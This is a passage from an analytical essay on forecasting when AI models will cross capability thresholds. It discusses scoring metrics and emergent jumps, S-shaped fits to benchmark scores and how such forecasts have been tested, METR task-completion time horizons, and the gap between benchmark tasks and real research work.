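Even a perfect record of partial progress may not measure what the planner cares about. A mathematical proof with one false step isn't a proof. An exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to break into a system, may have to get through several stages, and if it fails at the last one, the attacker doesn't get in. A security team is therefore right to score exploits as all-or-nothing, and the jump in success is a real jump in danger. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that the best metric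 arguably depends on what people want. For other work, partial success is useful. A draft contract with two bad clauses can still save a lawyer time, though an employer who wants to stop checking the work will need much greater reliability.

Where success is all-or-nothing, the threshold may also be lower than the success rate on single attempts suggests. If an exploit works 0.5% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 200 times has a more than 60% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts also help in finding a proof, if a computer can check each one. A developer who waits for a success rate of 50% before tightening security could therefore be far too late. Repeated attempts are less useful when failures have serious consequences or are hard to detect, as with a court filing that is due today.

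### What this means for premise 4

Premise 4 of the objection is that the trend does not show where the threshold lies. The 2023 paper by Schaeffer and colleagues weakens one argument for this premise. A flat line followed by a jump is now only weak evidence that the threshold's position was unforeseeable, because the scoring rule could have produced the same shape. If a task has well-defined steps and people have tracked them, a forecaster may be able to estimate the position years ahead. But that estimate comes from the step scores, the number of steps and the required success rate, none of which the trend in compute or loss provides.

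Researchers who find real jumps have shown that finer scoring sometimes reveals no sign of an ability before it appears, and that the point at which it appears can vary by chance. For those abilities, even good test data on smaller models doesn't show where that point will be. Researchers don't yet know how common such abilities are. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes from earlier work that choosing metrics carefully can make scaling less irregular but can't remove the irregularity entirely. Most of the evidence from repeated runs comes from small models and simple tasks, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* records continuing disagreement about how unpredictable the jumps are.

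Premise 4 holds on either view, since even an ability that improves smoothly has to reach a level that the trend does not specify. But the dispute does affect how much a forecaster can gain by collecting other data. A security team that wants to know when models will be able to write a certain kind of exploit should start recording success at each stage of the task now, while the overall success rate is still close to zero. If the stages improve steadily, the team can estimate a date. The team can't do this if one stage stays at zero, but it will know which stage to watch.

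## Predicting benchmark scores with S-shaped curves

Many forecasters use a benchmark score as a stand-in for the ability whose arrival they want to date. They fit an S-shaped curve to the scores of existing models, then find the amount of compute at which the curve reaches a target such as 90%. Researchers have checked such predictions against real models since 2020. The method does fairly well when scores are already rising and the model being predicted is not too much larger than the models in the fit. It can fail badly when scores are still close to zero.

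### From compute to a target score

The usual method has two steps, from compute to loss and then from loss to score. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, give a clear version for multiple-choice benchmarks. They measure a model's loss on the text of the correct answers, and predict it with

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training data, and E is the loss that would remain however large both became. The other letters are constants that they fit to small models. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so a forecaster who assumes a fixed ratio of data to model size can turn this into a formula for loss in terms of compute. The second step is a logistic curve with loss as its input:

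score = a/(1 + exp(−k(L − L₀))) + b

Here k is negative because scores rise as loss falls, b is roughly the score from guessing, and a + b is the highest score the curve allows.

The forecaster finds a date by working backwards through both formulas. Suppose today's largest model has a loss of 0.90 on some benchmark, of which 0.50 is irreducible, and each tenfold increase in compute cuts the remaining 0.40 by a fifth. Suppose also that the score runs from 0% to 100%, with L₀ = 0.82 and k = −20, which gives today's model a score of 17%. A score of 90% requires a loss of L₀ + ln(9)/k, or 0.71. The removable part of the loss must therefore fall from 0.40 to 0.21, which takes 2.9 orders of magnitude of compute, or about four years at the current rate. If the required loss were 0.69 instead, the date would be eight months later.

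Bhagia and colleagues tested the method by training 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and predicting the scores of two much larger ones. On four benchmarks the predictions were within about 2 percentage points of the actual scores. For the larger target model they predicted 51.3% on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and the model scored 51.6%. The average error on four other benchmarks was 6.9 points. The worst prediction was for a set of science questions, where they predicted 52.7% and the model scored 63.8%. The error was this large because both steps of the method erred in the same direction. They had already left out two benchmarks on which the small models did not improve steadily with scale.

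The first step takes more work than the formula suggests. *Small-Scale Experiments* describes fitting scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters after trying different numbers of training settings, such as learning rates, at each size. No law was visible with 4 settings per size, and the fitted law was accurate only with 256. The second step needs a new fit for each benchmark, because the traditional method, as *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes it, uses separate constants for each one. Some forecasters skip the loss and fit scores directly to the logarithm of compute, or to models' release dates.

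### Tests up to 2024

In 2020, soon after OpenAI published GPT-3's results, a forecaster made one of the first extrapolations of this kind. They plotted the scores of GPT-3's eight model sizes in 11 test categories against loss, then used OpenAI's scaling laws to convert loss into compute. The fits suggested that near-perfect average scores would take at least three more orders of magnitude of compute, and more likely five or six. The forecaster thought better methods might reduce that by about one order of magnitude.

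The forecaster added Google's PaLM to the graphs in 2022, and PaLM-2 and GPT-4 in 2023. PaLM-2's training compute was uncertain by a factor of almost four, which put it slightly above the average trend at the low end of that range and slightly below it at the high end. OpenAI had reported GPT-4's results on four of the more than 20 benchmarks in the original graphs. GPT-4 did better than predicted on one, worse on two and about as predicted on the other, and its average was right on the trend. The forecaster had already refitted the curves to include PaLM's scores and replaced OpenAI's scaling laws with DeepMind's newer ones, which showed how to reach the same loss with less compute, so these comparisons did not test the 2020 forecast itself. Four benchmarks are also a small sample, and GPT-4's better training methods should have put it somewhat above a trend based on compute.

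Changing the scaling laws made the predicted progress faster even before any new scores were added. On the 2023 graphs, reaching an average score of 90% required about one more order of magnitude of compute, and reaching 95% required about three. The last five points therefore took nearly three years of growth in compute, so the choice of target mattered at least as much as the fit.

Owen, a researcher at Epoch AI, ran the group's 2023 test, described in the first section. The test covered 36 model sizes from 11 model designs, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute, and used MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks from BIG-Bench. The average error on whole benchmarks was 6 points when predicting one order of magnitude of compute ahead, and it grew for predictions further ahead. On single tasks, more than half of the predictions were off by less than 10%, but a minority were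 off by far more, especially on multiple-choice tasks.

Averages are easier to predict because different tasks improve at different times. If 20 tasks each jump from 0% to 100% at a different amount of compute, their average climbs in small steps and looks almost smooth. The average is of little use to a planner worried about one of those tasks, such as writing a certain kind of exploit.

Owen also extrapolated to models that did not yet exist. The central estimate was that models would pass the human level on BIG-Bench, a score of 80%, at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 90% chance of doing so by 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The gap between those two figures equals 1.3 years of growth in compute.

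Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues made one of the most accurate predictions in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks* (2025, first released in 2024). They predicted a model's average error rate over 17 tasks to within one percentage point, from experiments that used a twentieth of its training compute. Fitting the relation between loss and error rate took about ten times as much compute as fitting the scaling law for loss. They chose tasks on which a small model already scored at least 10 points above chance.

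Research teams can rarely afford to train many models for a forecast. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead used about 100 public models from many developers. A statistical method identified the few combinations of benchmark scores that best distinguish the models. One combination, a kind of general ability score, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation across eight benchmarks. Within each developer's family of models, this score rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute.

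They then used logistic curves to predict performance on harder tasks from these general scores. Using only models weaker than Meta's smallest Llama-2 model, they predicted how stronger models would do on tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent. Using models weaker than GPT-3.5, they predicted how well GPT-4 would work as an agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps.

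This is good evidence that abilities rise together, but it does not by itself give a date. Ruan and colleagues need a new model's scores on easy tasks to predict its result on a hard one, and nobody has those scores until the model exists. A forecaster can try to project the general score from compute, but model families convert compute into ability at very different rates. A tenfold increase in compute raised the general score by 0.52 in the Llama-2 family and by only 0.13 in OPT, an older family from Meta. The date therefore depends on whose methods the forecaster assumes.

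### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways of making such forecasts. They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the earlier groups and predicted the scores of the best models in the next one. The table gives the typical error, with large misses weighted more heavily. The general ability score is similar to Ruan and colleagues' measure, and the Elo rating comes from people choosing between two models' answers.

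| Intermediate step | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| General ability score | 10.5 points | 8.2 points |
| Elo rating | 19.7 points | 9.5 points |

Release date predicted scores better than compute did whenever there was an intermediate step, perhaps because it also reflects improvements in methods. But a curve fitted to dates assumes that compute and methods will both keep improving at their past rates, so it cannot be used to predict a slowdown in either.

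Pimpale and colleagues used release dates and Elo ratings to forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. They forecast that at the start of 2026 models would score 54% in a simple setup and 87% in the best setups people could build around them. When the paper came out in early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in the simple setup and about 62% in the best public one, which was already above the simple-setup forecast for 2026. A date for reaching a given score on this benchmark means little unless the forecast also specifies how much work goes into the setup.

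*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) again drops the intermediate step and fits a simple formula directly to accuracy and compute. When fitted to training runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, the formula predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute with an average error below 3 points. The fit leaves out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, because their results were too noisy.

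Most of these tests treat the curve as fixed, although methods keep improving. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* tests this assumption with thousands of public models and six benchmarks. For each amount of compute, it estimates the score that only the top 2% of models exceed, and fits an S-shaped curve to that boundary. If the boundary doesn't move, about 2% of the next period's models should exceed it. On four of the benchmarks, the share was within two percentage points of this. On a set of hard math problems, the boundary has kept rising, so more of the newer models exceeded the earlier curve. A fixed curve for math would therefore give dates that are too late.

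The four stable benchmarks are weaker evidence than they seem. Each comparison was between two consecutive periods, most of them three months long, and covered only the amounts of compute that appeared in both. The comparisons therefore show that the curves stayed in place for a few months, but they do not test predictions for larger models.

Developers now also spend heavily on reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for good results. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits the success rate to the compute C spent on this practice with

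score = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where R₀ is the score before the practice begins, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets the steepness. The fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU hours, a GPU hour being one hour's use of one AI chip.

An S-shaped curve gives a date for reaching a threshold only if its ceiling is above that threshold. Suppose a model starts at 40%, has a ceiling of 80%, and B is 1. It scores 50% at a third of C_mid, 60% at C_mid and 70% at three times C_mid. A straight line that gains 10 points with each tripling of compute fits these three scores exactly. After one more tripling, the S-shaped curve gives 76% and the line gives 80%, a difference of only 4 points. After two more, the line reaches 90%, but the S-shaped curve never exceeds 80%.

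This problem also arises with real data. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fits both an S-shaped curve and a straight line to scores from reinforcement learning, and finds that both describe the observed range well. It also fits both to the first 200 steps of training and extends them to step 350, less than twice as far. Predicting whether more training will take a model to a distant target requires knowing which curve is right, and a good fit to past scores may not show which one is.

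### Why early scores give poor dates

The S-shaped curve is a straight line on the log-odds scale, so a forecaster can fit it with very few scores. But small errors in low scores become large errors in log-odds. A change of one percentage point moves the log-odds by about 0.34 at a score of 3%, compared with 0.04 at 50%.

Suppose three models, each trained with ten times the compute of the one before, score 3%, 5% and 8%. A straight line through their log-odds reaches 90% about 9 orders of magnitude of compute beyond the third model. If the true scores were 2%, 5% and 9%, it would reach 90% after 5.7 orders of magnitude, and if they were 4%, 5% and 7%, after 16. The table compares this with a benchmark on which the three models score 40%, 52% and 64%, with the same one-point errors in the first and last scores. The conversion to years assumes that compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude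 a year.

| Scores of the three models | Orders of magnitude to 90% | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 3%, 5%, 8% | 9.0 | 13 |
| 2%, 5%, 9% | 5.7 | 8 |
| 4%, 5%, 7% | 16 | 23 |
| 40%, 52%, 64% | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| 39%, 52%, 65% | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| 41%, 52%, 63% | 3.7 | 5.3 |

One-point errors therefore leave a range of 15 years in the first case and about one year in the second. The comparison is slightly unfair, because chance affects middling scores more than low ones. On a 500-question test, the typical error is about one point near a score of 5% and two points near 50%. With two-point errors, the range in the second case runs from 2.7 to 4.2 orders of magnitude, or about two years, which is still far narrower than 15 years.

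Three scores also can't show where the curve levels off. Some benchmarks contain ambiguous questions or wrong answer keys, so even an excellent model may not score 100%. If the ceiling in the second case were 95%, the distance to 90% would be 4.2 orders of magnitude instead of 3.3, and the date would be more than a year later.

When nearly all of the scores are close to zero, the fitted curve can be badly misleading. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) fitted an ordinary S-shaped curve to the scores of the two smallest models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on problems from a high-school math competition. The curve predicted a score close to 100% for the family's largest model, which actually scored 12%.

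They propose making the benchmark easier by giving hints. For example, they show the model part of a worked solution before it answers, and vary how much they show. Small models that fail every problem unaided can solve some with help, so their scores carry information again. Apart from a floor and a ceiling, the fitted formula is

score = 1/(1 + exp(−(β₁x + β₂H + β₃)))

where x is the logarithm of compute or model size and H is the amount of help. More help acts much like more compute. After fitting the three constants to small models at every level of help, the forecaster sets H to zero to predict how a large model will do unaided.

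With hints, the error for the largest Qwen2.5 model fell from 88 points to 3. Across all the models and benchmarks in the main comparison, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3. In one extrapolation, van Adrichem and colleagues used models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP to predict how a model trained with 10²³ FLOP would score on grade-school math problems. The prediction was within 3 points of the actual score of 25.9%. It used a different kind of hint, in which a stronger model that had seen the solution influenced the choice of each word.

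This is the best evidence so far that researchers can predict a score before it starts to rise, but it has important limits. Chance differences between training runs still affect the forecasts. The researchers forecast grade-school math scores from nine different sets of smaller models, and the mean error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2 when they used one model per size instead of averaging over several random seeds. They also left out cases in which even the largest model scored zero without hints, since predicting zero there would be trivial. The results therefore don't show how often the method would predict a rise that never came, which a developer deciding whether to pay for extra security would want to know. The method also needs a worked solution to every problem, so it can't be used on problems that nobody has solved.

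### Benchmarks that do not follow the curve

More data would solve some of these difficulties, but some benchmarks don't follow an S-shaped curve. Multiple-choice tests are a common example, because their scores also depend on the shifting probabilities of the wrong answers. Schaeffer and colleagues studied this effect in 2024. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a four-way question a probability of 40%. The model chooses correctly if the three wrong answers have 20% each, but incorrectly if one of them has the whole 60%, even though the loss on the correct answer is the same in both cases.

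Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these effects do not cancel out over many questions. Bhagia and colleagues nevertheless accurately predicted scores on several multiple-choice benchmarks from loss on the correct answers alone. This may work on some benchmarks because the probabilities that models assign to the wrong answers vary regularly enough when all the models share the same design and training data, as theirs did. Forecasters can't assume the same regularity when they compare models from different companies.

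Lourie and colleagues measured how common irregular results are, using the same experiments that Gadre and colleagues had used for their accurate prediction. Gadre and colleagues had averaged over 17 chosen tasks. Lourie and colleagues examined all 46 tasks individually and found steady, predictable improvement on 18, the source of the 39% figure. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to judge or showed no trend. An average over selected tasks hides what happens on each one, so both results can be true. The count also somewhat understates how well S-shaped curves fit, because it includes steep S-shaped rises among the failures of the straight-line pattern.

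Small changes to an experiment can also alter the pattern. Lourie and colleagues compared two research teams' results on a set of common-sense questions. One team's models improved steadily as loss fell, while the other's got better and then worse. The teams' setups differed in several ways, including the number of answer choices. A curve that fits one version of a benchmark may therefore give the wrong date for a threshold on another.

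Some researchers prefer curves with several bends, which join segments of different slopes. These can describe a score that stays flat, rises quickly and then slows in a way that an S-shaped curve doesn't capture. But they have more constants to fit, and a bend beyond the largest model can't be reliably detected from the data. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a curve of this kind predicted the scores of larger models slightly less accurately than the simpler formula, and its accuracy depended more on where the researchers divided the data.

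### Which dates the method can supply

The most successful tests cover one to four years' worth of growth in training compute. The table compares the compute of the model whose score researchers predicted with that of the largest model in the fit.

| Test | Increase in compute | Years at fivefold growth | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* | up to 6.7-fold | 1.2 | under 3 points on average |
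| Epoch AI, whole benchmarks | 10-fold | 1.4 | 6 points on average |
| Gadre and colleagues, average of 17 tasks | about 20-fold | 1.9 | within 1 point |
| Bhagia and colleagues, eight benchmarks | about 200-fold | 3.3 | 4 points on average |
| van Adrichem and colleagues, one benchmark with hints | 1,000-fold | 4.3 | within 3 points |

The longer extrapolations used the same training recipe for small and large models, but over four years developers will change their recipes several times. Epoch AI's test, which covered models from different developers, is closer to a forecaster's situation, and it had the largest average error in the table.

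An error of a few points in a score can be a large error in a date. On the benchmark with scores of 40%, 52% and 64%, log-odds rise by about 0.5 with each tenfold increase in compute. Suppose a forecaster predicts 90% for a certain year and the models score 84%. They need another 1.1 orders of magnitude of compute to reach 90%, so the prediction was about 1.6 years too early. If they score 96% instead, they passed 90% almost three years before the forecast date. On a steeper benchmark, such as the invented one in the first section with a slope of 2, the same errors would shift the date by only five to eight months. A forecaster should therefore check how steep the curve is near the target before relying on an average error in points.

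When a score on a stable benchmark is already rising, the method can often give a date to within a year or two. It then also weakens premise 4 of the objection, because the fit estimates the threshold's position in FLOP. That estimate comes from test results, not from the compute trend alone. When an ability is still at floor level, ordinary curves give no useful date. Hints may help if people can already do the task and write down how.

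Accurately predicting when models will reach a benchmark score does not establish when a real-world event will follow. The forecaster who extrapolated GPT-3's results thought that near-perfect scores on those benchmarks would make it fairly easy to automate many specific tasks, but would probably not be enough to automate most economic activity. A law firm committed to buying any system that scored 80% on its own test could use the method more directly to predict when it would buy one, once it had results from several generations of models and their scores had clearly begun to rise.

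## From benchmark trends to ability at real work

The usual objection is that a forecaster who extrapolates compute does not know how many FLOP a paralegal's job requires. Some forecasters extrapolate ability instead. Measuring ability in hours of work would let an employer state the threshold directly, for example as the ability to do a day's work without help. The time horizon comes closest to such a measure. A forecaster who uses it no longer needs a threshold in FLOP, but does need to know how an hour of test work compares with an hour of real work.

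### How METR builds a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* bases its time horizons on software tasks, measured by how long they take human experts. The shortest tasks are small steps in everyday computer work, and some of the longest are machine-learning research problems meant to take an expert about eight hours. Early in 2026, METR (2026) expanded the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

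METR times skilled people on the tasks, then has each model attempt them about eight times. It fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures, with the logarithm of human time as the input. In a simpler form, the curve is

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026) derives the horizon for any other success rate p from the same two constants:

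horizon at rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80% success, the bracketed term equals 1/4. A model with a 50% horizon of 10 hours therefore has an 80% horizon of 2.5 hours if β is 1, but one hour if β is 0.6. The 80% horizon is calculated from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon, not measured separately. METR (2026) warns that better results on the hardest tasks can lower the 80% horizon, because they flatten the whole curve.

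The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's 50% horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. A straight line on that scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. METR's first estimate, published in 2025, was a doubling time of seven months since 2019, with signs of a faster pace in 2024.

### The results of November 2026

Kinniment and colleagues now put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. They added harder tasks, and on those with checkable answers the best public models have 50% horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

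A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 2.6 doublings beyond 27 hours. At the current pace, models would reach it in about nine and a half months, around September 2027. An employer who needs 80% success would have to wait another seven months if β is 1, or another year if β is 0.6.

These dates apply to tasks like METR's. The November report also covered tasks that depend on judgment, and models did much worse on them. Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecaster can do little with a success rate of zero, for the same reason that floor-level benchmark scores give poor dates.

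Reinforcement learning probably explains the difference, because it works best when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that work that is harder to check may not have sped up in the same way. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons for other kinds of task, including self-driving and operating a computer, and found broadly similar growth, though the data for individual benchmarks were noisy. All of those tasks had clear scoring rules, so the comparison provides little evidence about work without them, such as noticing that a client's invoice looks wrong.

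### One scale for many benchmarks

METR's tests are slow and expensive to run, so many models have no measured horizon. Forecasters fill the gaps with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It gives each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and finds the values that best fit

score = 1/(1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's ability. The method can compare two models that never took the same test if other models took both of their tests. The original version used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs.

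The ability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year. Since nobody has an intuition for such a unit, the researchers also fitted a conversion to METR's horizons, measured in minutes:

time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

For models held out of the fit, the index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. A gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by about 7.6, which is a doubling every four months. This agrees well with METR's trend but doesn't independently confirm it, because the conversion from index units to horizon was fitted to METR's data.

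The exponential conversion also magnifies errors. When the paper appeared, the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other on the index, and a difference that small doubles the converted horizon.

### Errors in the level and errors in the rate

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope, so the doubling time stays the same and the crossing date shifts by a fixed amount. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how far this holds for METR's series. METR treats the average time of the people who completed a task as exact, even though some tasks had few successful attempts. For tasks with none, METR had to estimate a time.

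When ErnestScribbler allowed for this uncertainty, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between individuals would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the current rate. That error is trivial for someone choosing a career, and even a tenfold error would shift the predicted date by only a year. At the seven-month doubling time that METR first measured, a tenfold error would have shifted it by two years.

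Errors that grow with task length are more serious. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR used more skilled people to time its harder tasks, which would cause such an error. If the people who did the longest tasks worked twice as fast as those who did the one-hour tasks, the recorded times would understate the growth in task length by one doubling. The recorded rise from 1 hour to 27 hours would then represent 5.8 doublings instead of 4.8, and the true doubling time would be 3.0 months instead of 3.6.

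Changing the tasks can stretch the scale too. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa 2026) compares seven models that METR measured on both the old and the enlarged collection of tasks. Each doubling on the old scale corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. On that estimate, changing the tasks alone would make the same models seem to improve 20% faster. Seven models are too few to estimate the stretch precisely, and Costa calculates that detecting a stretch of 10% would take about 31 models. The November report changed the tasks again, so some of the fall in the doubling time since 2025 may come from the change in tasks.

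Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty either. Fithian re-estimated the horizons without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models passed 30 minutes some time ago, and above that point difficulty rises roughly as METR assumes.

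Estimates of the longest time horizons are also becoming less precise. METR reports that its results have become more sensitive to analysis choices as models solve most of its tasks, and that correcting one mistake cut recent horizons by up to 20%, or about five weeks of progress. Sampling error is much larger. The early 2026 estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which spans 13 months of progress.

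### Test hours and office hours

All of these errors concern how well METR measures ability on its own tasks. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the tasks themselves are the problem. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with published results from OpenAI and Google on AI agents doing real research inside those companies. At 80% success, the horizons estimated by converting the same models' index scores are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam blames benchmark design, which favors tidy tasks that a computer can grade.

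Naam also compares the companies' internal agents with the best model available on 1 September. That model's converted horizon is 26.7 hours, 133 times the horizon of OpenAI's internal agents (about 12 minutes) and 177 times that of Google's (about 9 minutes). These larger ratios are less informative because each compares one company's internal agents with the best model from any company.

OpenAI's own reports give a more mixed picture than a 12-minute horizon does. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge the results. A second report in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026), covers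 where the agents' performance remains uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents now complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, and that they succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models.

A success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of two or three hours. That is about a tenth of METR's 27 hours, a much smaller gap than at 80%. For both this success rate and the internal 80% horizon of 12 minutes to be right, success must fall very slowly as tasks get longer, with β at about 0.55. Agents would then fail at many short tasks and still complete a fair number of long ones. Averaging over such different kinds of work tends to produce this pattern, which also explains how a company with a 12-minute horizon can have an "intern"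 that handles some multi-day tasks.

Naam's essay takes up three objections to the comparison. One is that some of the internal tasks may be impossible, perhaps because the researcher's idea could not have worked. METR removes broken tasks from its collection, but nobody does this for a researcher's ordinary requests. Even a modest share of impossible tasks greatly shortens the 80% horizon. For example, suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and a β of 0.6 on feasible tasks. If 15% of tasks at every length are impossible, the model must succeed at 94% of the feasible ones to reach 80% overall.

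| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks feasible | 10 hours | 1 hour |
| 15% of tasks impossible | 5.5 hours | 6 minutes |

The 80% horizon falls tenfold without any change in the model, while the 50% horizon falls by less than half. If more than 20% of tasks were impossible, there would be no 80% horizon. Impossible tasks could account for much of the 33-fold gap, but to say how much, we would need to know their share in the companies' data. An employer may not care about the distinction, since a real job includes some requests that nobody can fulfil. A good employee notices them and says so.

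The size of the gap also depends on the choice of index. Naam's 26.7 hours comes from a comparison at 80% success, yet it almost equals the 50% horizon that METR measured directly for the best public models. If METR's 80% horizon is between a tenth and a quarter of its 50% horizon, it is roughly 3 to 7 hours, which is 13 to 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, not 133 times. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis with a more flexible statistical model, finds that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by about a factor of ten. If they are too long, the gap shrinks further.

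The remaining objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and nobody outside Anthropic can check whether it is. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam calls on Anthropic to publish figures like OpenAI's.

After these corrections, there is probably still at least a tenfold gap between test tasks and research work at OpenAI. Naam is right that a time horizon measured on METR's tasks does not carry over to office work, but the sizes of the ratios are much less certain.

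### A constant gap and a growing one

Even a large gap between test results and real work delays a crossing by a limited time if the gap stays the same size. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, real work would trail the tests by 18 months. The tenfold gap at 50% success would mean a delay of a year. A forecaster could add the delay to every date.

Naam also argues that the gap is growing. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. If this continues, ability at real work can't be dated by adding a fixed delay to the test trend. The table starts from an internal horizon of 12 minutes and a test horizon that is 33 times as long and doubles every 3.6 months. It shows how many months real work lags behind the tests in reaching 8-hour and 167-hour tasks.

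| Doubling time on real work | Delay for day-long tasks | Delay for month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| 5 months | 26 months | 32 months |
| 7.2 months | 37 months | 53 months |
| 12 months | 63 months | 100 months |

If the horizon on real work stopped growing, the delay would be infinite. The growth rate on real work therefore matters more to a forecaster than the size of today's gap.

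Four months of data from one company is very little evidence about that rate. METR's trend predicts about one doubling in four months, which is less than the uncertainty in a single model's horizon. A constant share of impossible tasks can't explain a growing gap, because it cuts every model's horizon by the same factor if β stays the same. A change in the mix of tasks could explain one, and OpenAI says that its researchers are giving agents increasingly complex work. If today's three-hour request is harder than one from June, the measured horizon will rise more slowly than the agents' ability. To separate changes in the requests from changes in ability, a company would have to keep a fixed sample of old requests and run each new model on it.

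### Whether the curve has begun to bend

Extrapolating METR's line also assumes that growth stays exponential. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of the 15 leading models in METR's data up to November 2025. On this curve, growth began to slow at the inflection point, 6 June 2025. They presented the sigmoid as a plausible alternative to METR's exponential, not as a rigorous forecast.

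The sigmoid fitted by Ge and colleagues had less than a tenth of the squared error of METR's curve, but the comparison favors the sigmoid. They measured errors in the horizon itself, so the few longest horizons dominate the total. METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon, which gives a 20% error the same weight at any length. The sigmoid also has an extra constant. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two curves are not directly comparable.

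They also offer a reason for a slowdown, using a second model in which the horizon depends on the product of two abilities. One is the ability of the basic AI model, and the other comes from training AI models to reason at length before answering, which companies began to do in 2024. Each follows its own sigmoid, so as one levels off the other takes over, and the product can look exponential for as long as new methods keep arriving. In their fit, the basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026.

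Scott Alexander's essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten) replies that every exponential must end, but that this is no reason to think a particular one is ending now. Forecasters have repeatedly predicted that the growth of solar power was about to level off, but it kept growing at the same rate. The United Nations made the same kind of mistake about falling birth rates. Alexander argues that people who expect a ceiling should explain what causes it and where it is, as an engineer could have done for the top speed of a ramjet aircraft.

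Anyone who can't do this should, in Alexander's view, assume that a trend is about halfway through its life. If it has lasted T years, the chance that it ends within the next t years is

t/(T + t)

Alexander's rule gives a 22% chance that scaling, after seven years, will end within two more. The result depends heavily on when the trend began. The rule counts from the last change in the trend, and METR's doubling time seems to have shortened in 2024. If so, the current trend is about two and a half years old, and the chance of another change within two years is 44%, though that change could be a further acceleration.

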